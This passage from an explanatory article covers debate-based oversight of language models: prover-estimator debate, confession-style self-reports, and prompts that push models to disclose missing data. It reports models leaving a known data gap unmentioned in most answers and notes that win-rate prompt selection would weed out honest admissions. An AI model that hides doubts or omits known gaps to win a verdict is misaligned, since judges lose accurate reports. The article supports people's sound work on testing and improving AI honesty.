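The experiment can't rule out simpler causes. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter run stopped after 120 updates because it had already taken four days. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result, since Damani and colleagues improved calibration in a 7-billion-parameter model with a similar penalty. However, they trained it on 20,000 questions with reliable answers. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on clear, checkable claims before any debate begins.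 Their trial shows that models don't learn the format just by using it, but it provides little evidence about how more capable models would do.

### Borrowing from these methods with a prompt

Someone who can't train the debater can still use the confession's structure. After the verdict, in the message that ends the debating role, they can also ask the debater to list the requirements its claim had to meet, judge with evidence whether it met each one, and list its doubts. Rocchia's record appeared in the same reply as the answer. A separate message might work better, but that experiment did not test one.

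A short instruction can do more than an elaborate form. In Rocchia's logs, the model failed to mention the missing data in 73 of 100 ordinary answers and in 70 of those with the structured record. When the prompt ended with "Be honest in your response", it failed to mention the gap in only 9. Most of the improved answers still relied on the outdated data but added a caveat, so a judge would have to read the caveat and act on it.

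Prover-estimator debate also suggests a procedure that needs no training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that both debaters read an argument one step at a time and say whether each step seems true, so that their token probabilities can be compared. If only text is available, the tester can ask each model several times and compare how often it says yes. A step that the arguing model doubts, or on which the two disagree, is a good place for the judge to start checking. The theorem's guarantees don't apply to models that haven't been trained this way, so the tester should first measure whether the doubtful steps are wrong more often.

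A tester can also penalise disclosure without training a model. If the tester keeps rewriting a debater's prompt and retains the versions that win the most verdicts, prompts that lead to admissions that lose debates will disappear. To avoid this, the tester can use separate prompts for the argument and the report, choosing the first by its win rate and the second only by how accurate the report is on claims with known answers.
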